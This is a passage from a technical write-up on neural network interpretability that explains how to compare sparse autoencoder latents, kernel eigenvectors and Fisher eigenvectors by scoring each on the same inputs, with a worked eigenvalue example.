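The links between features must be stable, as well as the features themselves. In one of the SAEs trained by Peng and colleagues, 87% of latents matched across two seeds. If matches at that rate were independent, both latents in a parent-child pair would match 76% of the time, and all three latents in a three-level chain would match 66% of the time. Even when all the latents match, the second SAE might link them differently, so researchers need to compare the links directly.

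### Comparing different types of feature

All four requirements assume that researchers can relate features at different levels. This is hard when the features come from different tools, because an SAE latent, a kernel eigenvector and a Fisher eigenvector are different mathematical objects. In Gemma-3-270M, a direction in the residual stream has 640 entries, and a direction across all the weights has about 270 million. A kernel eigenvector has at least one entry for every data point. Cosine similarity can only compare vectors with the same number of entries.

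One solution is to turn each feature into a list of scores on the same inputs:

| Feature | What it is | Score on input $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | A direction in activation space | Its activation on $x$ |
| Kernel eigenvector | A function on the data | Its entry for $x$, or an estimate if $x$ is new |
| Fisher eigenvector $v$ | A direction in weight space | $J_x v$, the change in the outputs for a small step along $v$ |

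A language model has many outputs, so $J_x v$ contains many numbers, and researchers would have to choose one or combine them into a single score. SAE latents usually have a score for each token, so comparing them with features of whole passages requires taking the average, the maximum or the score at one chosen token.

The conversion can be exact for Fisher and eNTK eigenvectors. A Fisher eigenvector's scores are proportional to the entries of the matching kernel eigenvector, apart from the softmax weighting described earlier.

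SAE latents and eigenvectors may not correspond one to one, even if they contain the same information. In the earlier four-token kernel, the eigenvector that separates punctuation from nouns has an eigenvalue of 5, and the one that separates the comma from the period has an eigenvalue of 1. A latent that fires only on the comma has the scores $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. After subtracting the mean, one third of its variance lies along the punctuation-noun eigenvector and two thirds along the comma-period one. A cutoff between the two eigenvalues would therefore keep one third of the latent's variance and discard the rest. Researchers should compare groups of features as well as individual ones, for example by testing how well the top eigenvectors together predict each latent's scores.

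Existing studies cover only parts of this comparison. Lin tested eNTK eigenvectors and principal components on the same passages, but not SAE latents or Fisher eigenvectors. Peng and colleagues used activations on shared texts to match SAE latents from two embedding models, whose activation spaces have no common coordinates. No published study seems to score SAE latents, kernel eigenvectors and Fisher eigenvectors on the same inputs. Such a study could show whether the tools find the same distinctions in the data, but researchers would still need interventions to learn whether the network uses them in the same way.
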